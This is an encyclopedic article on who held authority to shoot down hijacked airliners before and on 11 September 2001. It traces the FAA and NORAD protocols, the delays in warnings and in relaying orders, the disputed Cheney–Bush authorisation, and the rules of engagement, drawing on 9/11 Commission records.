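# Shoot-down authority over hijacked airliners after September 11

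## Who could order force against an airliner before September 2001

Shoot-down authority is the power to order the destruction of an aircraft in flight. If the aircraft is a hijacked airliner, whoever holds that power may have to decide within minutes, on incomplete evidence, whether to kill the passengers and crew to save people on the ground. On 11 September 2001, members of al-Qaeda hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in a Pennsylvania field. Permission to shoot reached the air defence sector only after all four had crashed. The United States later allowed certain generals to give the order themselves when there was no time to consult their superiors. Germany passed a law permitting shoot-downs, but its Constitutional Court overturned it in 2006.

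*Intercepts & Shoot Downs* (Costin, 2009), a survey of national policies, describes launching fighters to trail a suspected hijacked airliner as standard procedure in many countries for years before the September 11 attacks. American practice in the summer of 2001 fit this pattern, with a detailed procedure for following a hijacked aircraft but none for stopping one. After the attacks, governments also had to face the prospect of firing on the airliner.

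### Two agencies and a chain of command

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the civilian agency that regulates American aviation and runs air traffic control. In 2001 many of its controllers worked in 22 regional centres, each responsible for its own section of airspace. A Command Center in Herndon, Virginia, monitored the flow of traffic across the country, and an operations centre at headquarters in Washington took reports of accidents and hijackings. Staff at one centre did not necessarily know what staff at another knew.

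The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint command of the United States and Canada, defended their airspace. Its Northeast sector (NEADS), a control centre in Rome, New York, directed fighters over the part of the United States where all four hijackings later took place. NEADS reported to the Continental region's headquarters in Florida, which reported to NORAD headquarters in Colorado Springs. For this purpose, NORAD came under the National Military Command Center (NMCC), the Pentagon operations room that links the president and the defence secretary to the commands.

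NORAD had few aircraft ready. According to the 9/11 Commission staff statement *Improvising a Homeland Defense* (2004), seven alert sites remained in the United States, each with two fighters. The Northeast sector could call on four jets from two of these sites, Otis on Cape Cod and Langley in Virginia. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Return of NORAD* (2002), Major General Paul Weaver, who directed the Air National Guard at the time of the attacks, recalled well over 100 such sites during the Cold War. He said that after the Soviet bomber threat faded, some people doubted that the country needed even seven.

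The sites lay along the Atlantic, Gulf and Pacific coasts, and NORAD's radars faced outward too. The FAA ran the radars that covered the interior, and NORAD had no constant access to their displays. A NORAD spokesman told the magazine that the command had regarded domestic airliners as "friendly by origin". So if someone seized an aircraft between Boston and Los Angeles, NORAD would normally learn of it when the FAA called.

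### Launching, intercepting and firing

Launching fighters, intercepting an aircraft and firing on it were separate decisions that different people could make under different rules, but accounts of the attacks often treat them as one.

A scramble is a launch of alert fighters. The FAA's *Special Military Operations* (1998), the manual that controllers and the military shared, defines a scramble order as a command to be airborne within five minutes. The order does not determine what the jets will do once airborne.

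The same manual defines an intercept as an encounter with an airborne object or the tracking of one, usually along a path planned to reach it as fast as practicable. This covers shadowing an aircraft from behind as well as the more familiar manoeuvre of drawing level with the cockpit and trying to make the pilot respond, and neither requires a weapon. In a helicopter intercept, according to the FAA's *Intercept Procedures*, guidance for civilian pilots, the helicopter takes up a position off the left wing and slightly ahead, and its crew tries the radio, then flashing lights or a lit signboard, and then internationally agreed signals.

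NORAD could order some intercepts on its own authority. If a radar track appeared in the zones where aircraft approaching the country had to identify themselves, and neither NORAD nor the FAA could match it to a known flight, the NORAD facility could send fighters to investigate. A hijacked airliner was different because its identity was known, it had taken off from an American airport, and the law treated the hijacking as a crime in progress.

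Any decision to fire was governed by the rules of engagement, the standing orders that set out when, against whom and on whose authority a force may shoot. The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020) gives them three purposes: to pass on guidance from the president and the defence secretary, to control the shift from peace to combat, and to help commanders plan. It adds that they matter most where a commander may be unable to reach anyone higher. Someone deciding whether to shoot down an airliner ten minutes from a city would be in that position.

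American rules depend on two terms, "hostile act" and "hostile intent". A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property they have orders to protect. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent use of force against any of them. Hijackers who mean to crash an airliner commit no hostile act against the people below until impact. Anyone who wants to fire earlier has to infer intent from signs such as a heading, a descent, a silent radio, or perhaps a few words overheard from the cockpit. Nearly all of these signs could also come from a hijacker who only wants to land somewhere else, and some could come from a broken radio.

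According to the 9/11 Commission's final report, officials understood that an order to shoot down an airliner carrying passengers would have to come from the National Command Authority, which in 2001 meant the president and the defence secretary, or their deputies or successors. NORAD's rules on which general could declare an aircraft hostile were classified. The standing rules of engagement in force on 11 September dated from 15 January 2000; the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force* (2005) later replaced them.

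### The hijack protocol of 2001

No step in the hijack protocol led to an order to use force against the airliner. By statute, the FAA had sole charge of law enforcement on a hijacked aircraft from the time the doors closed after boarding until they opened to let the passengers off. Other departments, including the military, were to help when the FAA asked.

The FAA expected the pilot of a hijacked airliner to report the hijacking by radio or to set the transponder, the device that broadcasts an aircraft's identity and altitude, to 7500, the universal code for a hijacking. The controller told a supervisor, and managers passed the report up to the hijack coordinator at FAA headquarters, who was the director of the Office of Civil Aviation Security or someone the director had named. If the hijacking was confirmed, the coordinator telephoned the National Military Command Center (NMCC) and asked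 for a military escort.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Aircraft Piracy (Hijacking) and Destruction of Derelict Airborne Objects* (2001), an instruction dated 1 June, sets out the next steps. The NMCC's duty officer, the deputy director for operations, asked NORAD or another command whether it had suitable aircraft and forwarded the request to the defence secretary for approval. If the secretary's office agreed, the order went down through NORAD headquarters and the Continental region to the sector, which launched the fighters. The NMCC also told the hijack coordinator which squadron had the job, so that the FAA and the squadron could work together directly.

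The shared manual, the FAA's *Order 7610.4J* (1998, with amendments up to July 2001), gave a fighter escort three purposes, which were to track the hijacked flight, report anything unusual, and help search and rescue if needed. The control tower told the pilot that this was a hijack escort and asked for an "armament safety check". Controllers then steered the fighter in from the rear to a point five miles directly behind the airliner, at the same height, speed and heading, where nobody aboard could see it. They spoke to the escort on a separate frequency so that the hijackers would not overhear. If the fighter lost radio contact with its controllers, the pilot was to break off. When the airliner came down to land, the escort was to stay out of the airport's approach airspace and wait for instructions.

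The Joint Chiefs listed "intercept" among the kinds of help the military could give, whereas the Commission's staff wrote that the protocols "did not contemplate an intercept". These statements are consistent because they use the word in different senses. The plan provided for a fighter to find and follow the airliner, but not for it to pull alongside, signal, or try to turn the airliner away.

The Joint Chiefs' hijack instruction barred military personnel from taking part in a search, seizure or arrest, and it specified that this ruled out using military aircraft as platforms for gunfire against suspected hijackers. The passage is part of the rules on helping the police and does not limit the president's power to defend the country. But an officer who consulted the instruction in the summer of 2001 would have found this prohibition and no way to get an exception.

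The second half of the document sets out a procedure for shooting down derelict airborne objects, such as runaway balloons, kites, unmanned rockets and drones. The NMCC was to gather the object's position, height and remaining fuel, work out which command could destroy it, and send the request to the defence secretary for approval. The Pentagon had no comparable written procedure for an airliner.

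The instruction made one exception to the need for the defence secretary's approval, for "immediate responses". The term came from a separate Pentagon directive on aid to civil authorities and covered urgent action by a local commander to save lives, prevent suffering or limit great damage to property. A commander might reasonably have relied on this exception to launch fighters, but it is much less likely to have covered firing a missile, because the instruction also banned gunfire.

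Under the previous edition of the instruction (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1997), requests for help with a hijacking already went to the defence secretary, and immediate responses were already exempt. This does not support the suspicion of some writers, based on the 2001 edition's date three months before the attacks, that the Pentagon had just taken authority away from commanders in the field. The main change on this point was that the 2001 edition repeated the exemption in its opening statement of policy. The 1997 edition was also more explicit about stealth. It required pilots to intercept "without being sighted" and stay far enough back not to set off the airliner's warning systems.

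The Commission's staff found that the protocol assumed a hijacked aircraft would be easy to identify and would not try to disappear. It also assumed that there would be time to work through the FAA and NORAD chains of command, and that the hijacking would take the traditional form, in which the hijacker wants something and needs the aircraft intact to get it. The staff judged the protocol "unsuited in every respect" to what happened on September 11.

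The documents support that account of what planners had in mind, although it was written with hindsight. The FAA manual has a section on relieving an escort that runs low on fuel, and the Joint Chiefs told pilots to follow a hijacked aircraft heading for Cuba and turn away before Cuban airspace. Both provisions assume a flight that lasts several hours and ends on a runway. The last hijacking before September 2001 to involve American controllers, FAA management and the military together also ended on a runway. In February 1993, a man with a starting pistol diverted a Lufthansa flight to New York and gave himself up after it landed.

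The Commission's final report records that NORAD had devised exercises around aircraft used as weapons, and that one planner proposed a scenario in which a hijacked airliner crashed into the Pentagon. Colleagues dropped the idea as unrealistic and as a distraction from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea. In these scenarios the aircraft came from overseas, which left time to identify it and launch fighters. So even people who had given up the third assumption, that a hijacking would take the traditional form, kept the second, that there would be time to respond.

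### Korean Air Lines 007 and Article 3 bis

International law had its own rule about firing on civil aircraft, which came out of a case that did not involve hijacking. On 1 September 1983 Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747 flying from Anchorage to Seoul, drifted hundreds of kilometres off course and crossed Soviet territory over Kamchatka and then Sakhalin. A Soviet fighter shot it down near Sakhalin, killing all 269 people on board. The Soviet government called the flight an American spying mission. Ten years later, investigators for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, concluded that the crew had left the autopilot in the wrong mode without noticing.

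The Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty on which international aviation rests, did not expressly ban shooting at civil aircraft. It only required states to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when making rules for military ones. To address this, ICAO's member states agreed at a special session in Montreal on 10 May 1984 to add Article 3 bis. Ratification took until October 1998, so the amendment was not yet in force when an American cruiser destroyed Iran Air 655 in 1988.

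Under the *Protocol relating to an amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation*, states "recognize" that each of them must "refrain from resorting to the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight". If they intercept one, they must not endanger the aircraft or the lives of those on board. The word "recognize" was chosen to present the ban as existing law, which is one reason many lawyers hold that it binds countries that never ratified the amendment, including the United States. A state may still order an aircraft to land if it has entered the state's airspace without permission, or if there are good grounds to think that someone is using it for purposes at odds with the Convention, but the state must respect the ban on weapons when it enforces the order. On that wording, the people inside an airliner remain protected even if someone is misusing the aircraft.

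Article 3 bis also says that the ban does not modify the rights and obligations of states under the UN Charter. The relevant right is self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", under Article 51. In a 2026 statement on conflict zones, ICAO summarised Article 3 bis as an explicit prohibition on using weapons against civilian aircraft and omitted this reservation. That summary is adequate for a missile battery near an air route, but for a hijacked airliner the reservation is the part in dispute.

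Lawyers who read the reservation broadly argue that hijackers who steer an airliner at a city are carrying out an armed attack, and that the Charter preserves the right to repel one. On this reading, the state may fire if nothing less will work and the harm it prevents is greater than the harm it does. These lawyers can point to the UN Security Council resolution of 12 September 2001, which condemned the attacks and affirmed the right of self-defence. The narrower reading starts from the Charter's purpose, which is to regulate force between states. If no foreign government backs the hijackers, it is doubtful that Article 51 applies, and if it does not, the reservation has nothing to preserve. Neither reading had been tested on a hijacked airliner before 2001. The drafters had been thinking of a state that fires on a stray foreign aircraft, and the article does not mention hijacking.

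The Chicago Convention is an agreement between governments about each other's aircraft, and Article 3 bis is widely read as protecting only foreign airliners, not those a state has registered itself. On that reading, an American jet flying from Boston to Los Angeles would fall outside the article, however one interprets the reservation. Any legal limit on shooting it down would have to come from American law.

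## How the shoot-down order travelled on the morning of 11 September

On 11 September 2001 the military needed both a hijacking warning from the FAA and permission to fire. They arrived late and by different routes. The 9/11 Commission's staff reconstructed the timing from radar data, control-room tapes, telephone logs and notes made that morning. All times are Eastern Daylight Time.

### The warning for each flight

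American 11 left Boston for Los Angeles at 8:00. Just before 8:25, a controller at the FAA's Boston Center heard a voice on the radio telling people not to move and realized the plane had been hijacked. Managers passed the news up the FAA's chain, as the protocol required. It reached the Command Center at 8:28 and headquarters in Washington at 8:32, but nobody at headquarters called the Pentagon.

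At 8:34 Boston Center tried on its own initiative to reach the military through an FAA facility on Cape Cod. It also tried an alert site in Atlantic City, which its staff did not know had closed. At 8:37:52 they reached the Northeast Air Defense Sector and requested fighters. The person who answered asked whether this was an exercise.

The sector's commander, Colonel Robert Marr, ordered the two F-15s at Otis to battle stations and telephoned Major General Larry Arnold, who commanded the Continental region. Under the protocol, the defence secretary's office had to approve a launch, but Arnold told Marr to "go ahead and scramble the airplanes, and we'd get permission later", and only then called NORAD headquarters. The scramble order went out at 8:46, seconds before American 11 hit the North Tower of the World Trade Center. The jets were airborne at 8:53. The hijackers had switched off American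 11's transponder, so the sector had no target to give the pilots and sent them to wait in military airspace off Long Island.

| Flight | FAA first suspects a hijacking | Military hears | Crash | Time lost inside the FAA | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:25 | 8:38 | 8:47 | 13 min | 9 min |
| United 175 | 8:53 | 9:03 | 9:03 | 10 min | none of use |
| American 77 | by 9:21 | 9:36, as an unidentified aircraft | 9:38 | at least 15 min | 1–2 min |
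| United 93 | 9:32 | 10:07 | 10:03 | 35 min | none (4 min after the crash) |

Nine minutes was the longest warning of the day, and the military had it only because Boston Center broke the rules.

The controller responsible for United 175 was also searching for American 11. By 8:53 he was telling a colleague that there might be another hijacking. A manager at New York Center tried to alert the regional managers but was told that they were discussing a hijacked aircraft and did not want to be disturbed. New York Center telephoned the sector at 9:03, about when United 175 hit the South Tower.

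American 77 disappeared from the screens at Indianapolis Center at 8:56. The controller there did not know about the events in New York and assumed that it had crashed. But the aircraft had turned round, and it flew east towards Washington for 36 minutes before anyone noticed it. The sector learned that American 77 was missing at 9:34, and only by luck, when it rang the FAA's Washington Center about a different aircraft. Two minutes later Boston Center reported an unidentified aircraft six miles from the White House. Nobody yet realised that it was American 77. The aircraft struck the Pentagon at 9:37:46, when the fighters from Langley were about 150 miles away. The sector had launched them in response to a false report.

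The FAA knew about United 93 for much longer. At 9:32 a controller at Cleveland Center heard a hijacker say that there was a bomb on board, and FAA headquarters knew by 9:34. At about 9:36 Cleveland Center asked the Command Center whether anyone had requested fighters, and offered to call a nearby base itself. The Command Center replied that people well above them in the chain of command had to decide that. At 9:49 a manager at the Command Center raised the question with headquarters again, and someone there answered, "God, I don't know". The manager said that somebody would have to decide within about ten minutes, and headquarters replied that everybody had just left the room.

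On a tape from 9:53, someone at headquarters says that two senior officials are discussing a scramble. According to the notes to the 9/11 Commission's final report, neither official could recall the conversation, and one of them, acting deputy administrator Monte Belger, later said he did not believe it had happened. Headquarters did not request a scramble. United 93 crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03:11. Four minutes later Cleveland's military liaison, unaware of the crash, called the sector and gave the aircraft's last known position.

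Boston and Cleveland had much the same information, and both could telephone the sector. Boston called without asking permission, while Cleveland asked first and never got a decision. If Cleveland had called when it offered to, the sector would have been told 27 minutes before the crash.

For almost three years the public had a different account. In May 2003 NORAD officials testified that the FAA had told the sector about United 93 at 9:16 and about American 77 at 9:24, which would have given the military 47 minutes to respond to United 93 and 14 to respond to American 77. The 9/11 Commission's staff found that both times were wrong. At 9:16 United 93 was still flying normally, twelve minutes before its last routine contact, and the 9:24 entry in the sector's log carries the tail number of American 11. The officials had relied on an account that made the morning seem more orderly than it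 was, which is a reason to prefer tapes and logs to recollection where they disagree about the shoot-down order.

### The separate conferences

After the second tower was hit, the FAA, the White House and the Pentagon each opened a conference call to bring the agencies together. The 9/11 Commission's final report concluded that none of these calls included the right people from both the FAA and the Defense Department, at least before 10:00.

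The FAA's call began at about 9:20. An officer at the NMCC, the Pentagon operations room, joined it but listened only occasionally because it provided little useful information. Belger was frustrated to learn later that the military had not been on the call.

Richard Clarke, the president's counterterrorism adviser, ran a White House video conference from the Situation Room. It began at 9:25, and the FAA and the CIA joined at 9:40. For the first hour, none of the Pentagon officials managing the crisis took part. The video link did not reach the area of the NMCC where the officers on duty were working, so the defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs had to leave those officers when they later joined the video conference. One participant recalled the two calls as "competing venues for command and control and decisionmaking".

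The NMCC's call mattered most, because an order to NORAD would normally go through that room. The Pentagon had no conference set up for a terrorist attack inside the country. The duty officer opened a general "significant event" call at 9:29, ended it at about 9:34, and replaced it at 9:37 with an "air threat conference", which ran for more than eight hours. Operators could not get the FAA onto the line because of faulty equipment and trouble finding secure telephone numbers. NORAD asked three times before 10:03 whether the FAA was there. The FAA representative who joined at 10:17 had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to anyone who did.

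As a result, news of United 93 went from the FAA to the Secret Service and then to the White House, which told the NMCC at about 10:03. At 10:07 NORAD's representative on the air threat conference said that NORAD had no indication of a hijacked aircraft heading for Washington. The Secret Service's information was also unreliable. It seems to have come from an FAA display of the flight's projected path, which still showed the aircraft approaching the capital after it had crashed.

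The president's orders to NORAD should have passed through Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, but he was missing too. He had gone out to the Pentagon car park to help the wounded, and he did not reach the NMCC until shortly before 10:30. The president spoke to him briefly just after 10:00, but neither mentioned shooting down airliners.

### From the White House shelter to the sector

Secret Service agents took Vice President Dick Cheney into the tunnel leading to the shelter under the White House at 9:37. The Commission estimated that he entered the shelter's conference room at about 9:58. A minute later, the White House used the air threat conference call to ask for a fighter patrol above Washington. The F-16s from Langley were arriving there at about that time.

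Between 10:10 and 10:15, a military aide told Cheney that a hijacked aircraft was 80 miles out and asked for authority to engage it. Cheney gave it. His chief of staff, Scooter Libby, said that he took about as long as a batter takes to decide whether to swing. A few minutes later the aide reported the aircraft at 60 miles and asked again, and Cheney again said yes. Anthony Barnes, a naval officer on duty in the shelter, described such an exchange to the journalist Garrett Graff. According to *Behind the 9/11 White House Order to Shoot Down U.S. Airliners* (Graff, 2019), Barnes asked a second time on purpose, because he was an aviator and wanted no mistake about what the vice president had just permitted.

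Joshua Bolten, the deputy chief of staff, was sitting at the same table. After what he called a quiet moment, he suggested that Cheney call President George W. Bush to confirm the order. The White House switchboard logged the call at 10:18. It lasted two minutes, and Bush confirmed the order.

| Time | Step | Record of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:03 | United 93 crashes | Flight recorder and radar | – |
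| 10:10–10:15 | Cheney authorises fighters to engage | Notes by Libby and by Lynne Cheney | 7–12 min after the crash |
| 10:14–10:19 | An officer at the White House relays this repeatedly to the NMCC | Transcript of the air threat conference (accurate to about 3 min) | Up to 4 min to the first relay |
| 10:18 | Bush confirms by telephone | Switchboard log, president's diary, Libby's notes | 3–8 min after Cheney's first authorisation |
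| 10:31 | The Continental region sends the order to its sectors | Region's chat log | 12–17 min after the relays to the NMCC |
| 10:32 | Staff on the sector floor read it | Sector tape | 1 min |
| Never | The sector tells its pilots | Interviews with sector staff | – |

The time from Cheney's first authorisation to the region's message was between 16 and 21 minutes. Deciding took very little of that time, and getting word from the White House to the Pentagon took only a few minutes. Most of the delay came between the NMCC and General Arnold's headquarters in Florida, and the Commission could not find out how the order got from one to the other. General Ralph Eberhart, NORAD's commander, could not clarify this. He was travelling from his office to the operations centre in Cheyenne Mountain, roughly half an hour away, and said the order had already gone down the chain when he arrived.

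The raw log entries show what the region's staff believed during the gap. They appear in the 9/11 Commission's *Memorandum for the Record*, a preliminary staff paper written to answer a commissioner's question about where shoot-down authority lay. At 10:11 the Western sector, which guarded the other side of the country, asked the region what rules of engagement it was working under. At 10:14 the region cleared the sectors to load live missiles, but at 10:16 it said that peacetime rules still applied. The Western sector asked for help with the rules again at 10:24. The region replied at 10:26 that they were "still peacetime ROE" and that the National Command Authority was working on changes. By then the NMCC had known of the vice president's clearance for at least seven minutes, or for fourteen by its own chronology, which puts the first relay at 10:12.

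An untimed note in NORAD's command log, cited in the same paper, says the vice president had directed that any threatening aircraft over Washington could be engaged. Its place in the log suggests a time of about 9:30, when Cheney was still in his office and the Pentagon had not been hit. The staff marked the note as an anomaly. Someone may have written it in the wrong space later in the morning.

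NORAD may not have needed the order. The staff found that NORAD's classified rules, as amended in 1999, left its commander the power to declare forces hostile and order engagements in peacetime, and that the definition of a hostile force included civilians and terrorists. They wrote that shoot-down authority "may have existed at a level below" the president and the defence secretary, depending on how one interpreted events. But they cautioned that the rules were written with an attack from abroad in mind, and that the Joint Chiefs' standing rules did not cover peacetime operations inside the United States. *Commission Meeting with the President and Vice President of the United States* (Zelikow, 2004) records that when a commissioner asked Bush and Cheney about this in April 2004, both agreed that nobody in the Defense Department had had authority to shoot down hijacked airliners before the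 attacks. No NORAD commander used such a power that morning. The staff thought that Eberhart's authority became clear at 10:46, when the Joint Chiefs raised the alert level to DEFCON 3, which brought looser rules into force.

The order also changed as it travelled. The officer at the White House told the NMCC that fighters could engage an inbound aircraft if they could verify that it was hijacked. According to the NMCC's chronology for 10:16, the vice president had cleared them to engage any aircraft flying towards Washington without authorisation. At 10:31 the region told the sectors that they could intercept "tracks of interest and shoot them down if they do not respond". At 10:42 it added that the purpose was to save lives on the ground.

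These are different orders. Under the first, a pilot would have to establish that hijackers were in control, though nobody had said how, while under the third, a pilot could fire on an airliner whose radio had failed. The requirement to establish a hijacking, which should have protected innocent flights, was lost as the order was relayed, and the surviving logs do not show who removed it or whether anyone meant to.

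At a hearing in June 2004, the 9/11 Commission (2004) played a tape of the message arriving on the sector floor. A supervisor tells the controllers to read it and says the region's commander has declared that they can shoot down aircraft that do not respond. The controllers acknowledge this, but then one of them says the director of operations "is saying no". The supervisor, puzzled, asks whether there is a conflict and gets the reply "Right now no, but". The supervisor then rereads the message aloud with the vice president's name in it.

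The message went no further. Colonel Marr told the 9/11 Commission's staff that he had not passed it on because he did not know its ramifications. The mission crew commander and the senior weapons director said they had been unsure how the pilots would, or should, act on it. At 10:10 the mission crew commander had told the floor that the Langley fighters had no clearance to shoot, and their only instruction was to "ID type and tail", which meant identifying an aircraft's type and reading the registration on its tail.

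Marr and Arnold had acted decisively earlier that morning. Marr asked for a launch within minutes of Boston's call and took Arnold's word that permission would follow. Yet when he received permission to shoot down airliners two hours later, he did not pass it on. The obvious difference is that a sector can recall a fighter launched by mistake but cannot undo a shoot-down. The message also named no aircraft and did not specify what counted as a failure to respond or who would make the final judgement. An officer could reasonably want those answers before telling a pilot that he was free to destroy an airliner, but nobody in the sector seems to have gone back up the chain of command to get them.

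Senior officials also did not know that the order had not reached NORAD's pilots. At 10:39 Cheney briefed Rumsfeld on the air threat conference. Rumsfeld asked whom he had given the order to and whether it had reached the aircraft. Cheney said it had, and that he understood the fighters had "already taken a couple of aircraft out". Rumsfeld replied that the Pentagon could not confirm this. Both of Cheney's statements were wrong about NORAD's pilots. He had given the order and had heard that an aircraft was down in Pennsylvania, so it was natural to suppose that fighters had shot it down.

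### Whether the president had already approved

The vice president is not in the military chain of command, so Cheney's order was valid only if he was passing on a decision by Bush. Both men told the Commission that they had discussed the matter in an earlier call, just after Cheney entered the shelter's conference room, and that Bush had approved.

Their account comes mainly from a joint interview in the Oval Office on 29 April 2004, more than two and a half years after the attacks, in which each heard the other's answers. When the government released a summary of the interview, The Intercept (2022) reported that nobody had recorded the interview and that the summary was the only known official record. The Commission's executive director drafted the summary from notes and did not try to give the exact words.

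According to Zelikow, Cheney said that he had spoken to Bush three times before giving the order, once each from his office, the tunnel, and the shelter. Bush approved a shoot-down before 10:00 in the shelter call, which was about what the fighters over Washington should do. Bush remembered the conversation but was unsure whether he had been on Air Force One, on the tarmac, or on the steps up to the aircraft. When a commissioner pressed Cheney on the times, Bush cut in: "Look, he didn't give orders without my permission."

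Two other people supported them. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, sat next to Cheney in the conference room. She remembered hearing him tell the president that the patrols were up and that the pilots would want to know what to do, and then say "Yes sir". Cheney's military aide believed the two had spoken at that point, but he had not heard what they said.

There is no written record of the call. The 9/11 Commission had the switchboard's telephone logs, the transcript of the air threat conference, logs from the Secret Service and the Situation Room, and four more from the White House Military Office. It also had the notes that Libby and Lynne Cheney, the vice president's wife, were taking in the room. Both sets of notes record the vice president's later authorisations but no earlier call to the president. Bolten suggested ringing Bush because he had heard no previous discussion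 of the subject. Shoot-down authority first appears in notes from Air Force One at 10:20, when the press secretary, Ari Fleischer, wrote that Bush had told him of it. At 10:03, Clarke said on the White House video conference that they were asking the president for authority to shoot, and confirmation reached that conference at 10:25.

The timing is also a problem for Cheney's account. He told the commissioners that two logs recorded him in the shelter at 9:44, which would leave plenty of time for a call before 10:00. But the Secret Service logged his wife's arrival at the White House at 9:52, and she joined him while he was still in the tunnel. According to her notes, he was on the telephone there at 9:55. The shelter's log records his arrival at 9:58, and an agent who came in with him made a call to headquarters that was logged at 10:00. If 9:58 is right, Bush had about two minutes to give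 his approval before 10:00. Rice put the conversation a few minutes after they came in, perhaps five, which would make it closer to 10:03.

The call may still have happened. The Commission warned that the records were incomplete, and Bush complained that the line to the shelter kept cutting out. The Commission wrote that the call "would have taken place" before 10:10 to 10:15, and that no documentary evidence for it existed. Vanity Fair (2004) read this wording as a sign of deep scepticism among commissioners and staff, who knew that a plainer conclusion could draw them into a political fight.

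Graff goes further and judges that most of the evidence points to Cheney having given the order on his own. He argues partly that Rice must have misremembered when the conversation took place, because the patrols were largely not in place until early in the ten o'clock hour. Radar data weaken this argument by placing the Langley fighters over Washington at about 10:00, the time her account requires. The words she remembered also suit an earlier call better than the one at 10:18, because by then Cheney had already said what the pilots should do and would have had no reason to ask.

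Graff also interviewed Andrew Card, the president's chief of staff, who said he had watched Bush authorise the shoot-down by telephone from his desk on the aircraft. Card's account establishes that Bush gave the approval, but not when he gave it, since Card could have been watching the call at 10:18.

The written evidence tends to suggest that Bush had not approved the order before Cheney gave it. Witness testimony tends to support an earlier approval, but the witnesses include Bush and Cheney, who had the most reason to want that to be true. The answer made less practical difference than the argument over it suggests. If Cheney did act alone, Bush confirmed the order between three and eight minutes later, and the region did not send it to the sectors until 10:31. On either account, the order had the president's approval by the time it reached anyone who could have told a pilot to fire.

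### The Andrews fighters

While NORAD's order got no further than the sector, another version reached pilots by a route outside NORAD. The 113th Wing of the District of Columbia Air National Guard, which was not one of NORAD's alert units, flew F-16s from Andrews Air Force Base in Maryland, just outside Washington. That morning its commander, General David Wherley, heard second-hand that the Secret Service wanted fighters in the air. The request had come through FAA headquarters, which was on an open line to the president's protection detail, and then through the control tower at Andrews.

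Wherley contacted the Secret Service and reached an agent who had a telephone at each ear, one connected to Wherley and the other to an agent at the White House. The White House agent said the instructions were coming from the vice president. They were to put aircraft up, protect the White House, and take out any aircraft that threatened the Capitol. Wherley translated this into the military term "weapons free", which left the decision to fire with the lead pilot. The instruction had been passed on four times by the time it reached a pilot, and nobody who passed it on before Wherley was in the military chain of command.

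The 9/11 Commission found that the first Andrews jet took off at 10:38 and that Wherley gave the weapons-free instruction to pilots who launched at 10:42 and afterwards. Miles Kara, a former member of the Commission's staff, later reexamined these flights in oredigger61's article series *9-11*. The first pilot, Major Hutchison, took off without authority to fire and landed about seven minutes later. The two F-16s that followed carried only guns. A handwritten flight strip, which is hard to read, seems to show that they took off at 10:51, nine minutes later than the Commission's time.

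The pilots did not agree with their general, Wherley, about what he had told them, or when. Marc Sasseville, who led the pair, told the 9/11 Commission that he had been flying for 20 minutes before Wherley gave him authority to intercept, and that he still had no rules of engagement then. That puts his authority to intercept at 11:02 or 11:11, depending on which take-off time is right. He said that the phrase "weapons free" came later in the day, and that a faxed set of rules did not confirm his authority to shoot until the afternoon. Another pilot, Caine, told the Commission that Wherley had given them short, clear rules, and that he and Sasseville had known before take-off that they needed some. As Caine remembered the rules, the pilots were weapons free around the capital against any aircraft identified as hijacked. The interviewer noted that Wherley remembered briefing Sasseville but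 not Caine.

The Commission's final report followed Wherley's account. The pilots' memories cast some doubt on it, and there is no tape of the conversation to settle the question. If Wherley was right, the Andrews pilots could destroy an aircraft on their leader's judgement, while the Langley pilots circling the same city could only identify one. If Sasseville was right, neither set of fighters over Washington knew that it could shoot for a good part of the morning.

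On either version, the two groups were not working to a common plan. The Commission found no evidence that NORAD headquarters or the officers in the NMCC knew that morning that the Andrews jets were up, or what rules they were flying under. Bush did not know either. When the Commission's chairman told him in 2004 that fighters had launched on the Secret Service's instructions, outside NORAD's chain of command, Bush was surprised and asked him to repeat it, according to Zelikow. If Wherley's memory is good, permission to fire reached a pilot by an improvised route that bypassed everyone whose job was to know which other aircraft were in the sky.

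The Pentagon did not circulate written rules until after 1:00 p.m., and it faxed them to Andrews at 1:45. The rules did not end the confusion. According to chat logs in the National Archives, the Northeast sector complained later that afternoon that the rules in its daily tasking order conflicted with those from the Joint Chiefs, and asked the region for a corrected version. At 12:46 p.m. on 12 September, NORAD told all its regions which rules now applied and cancelled the weapons-free zone over Washington.

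## Whether faster authority would have changed the outcome

The vice president's order took 16 to 21 minutes to reach the Northeast sector, and the sector did not pass it on. A faster order would have made no difference for three of the four hijacked flights, because no armed fighter was close enough to fire. It is harder to judge whether one would have mattered for United 93. NORAD's generals may also have had more authority to act than they used.

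### What the written rules allowed

NORAD had separate rules of engagement for peacetime, transition and war. The choice between them depended mainly on the military's alert level, or DEFCON, which runs from 5 in normal times down to 1. According to the 9/11 Commission staff's memorandum on shoot-down authority, peacetime rules applied at DEFCON 5 and 4, and transition rules at 3, 2 and 1. At DEFCON 1, NORAD's commander could order wartime rules.

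The peacetime rules already let NORAD's commander order an engagement. The transition rules also gave an emergency power to officers whose titles the government redacted from the declassified copy. If they judged that an actual attack on the United States or Canada was under way, they could declare forces hostile and, if necessary, order an engagement.

Commanders could also bypass the alert scale. NORAD's commander could bring in wartime rules everywhere by declaring an air defence emergency, and a region or sector commander could do so for his own area by declaring "Air Defense Warning Red". The rules left this to the commander's judgement, at any time and at any DEFCON. Under that wording, General Arnold in Florida or Colonel Marr in Rome, New York, could have changed the rules for his own fighters without calling Washington, but there is no sign in the logs that either did.

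The Joint Chiefs' standing rules were ambiguous on shoot-down authority. They gave the power of national self-defence to the National Command Authority and also to the most senior commanders within their own areas, including NORAD's American commander. But they left peacetime operations at home to separate rules, decided case by case. The staff wrote their paper before seeing the transcript of the air threat conference.

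The 9/11 Commission's final report gives only the narrower view, that the order had to come from the National Command Authority. Both accounts can be right, since one describes what the rules permitted and the other what officers believed. Major James Fox, the sector's senior weapons director, told Commission interviewers that the sector could launch fighters itself. But he had learned in training that it needed approval from above NORAD, for example from the Joint Chiefs, even to intercept an aircraft that had taken off inside the country. An officer who thought he needed permission to intercept an airliner was unlikely to think his own commander could order it shot down.

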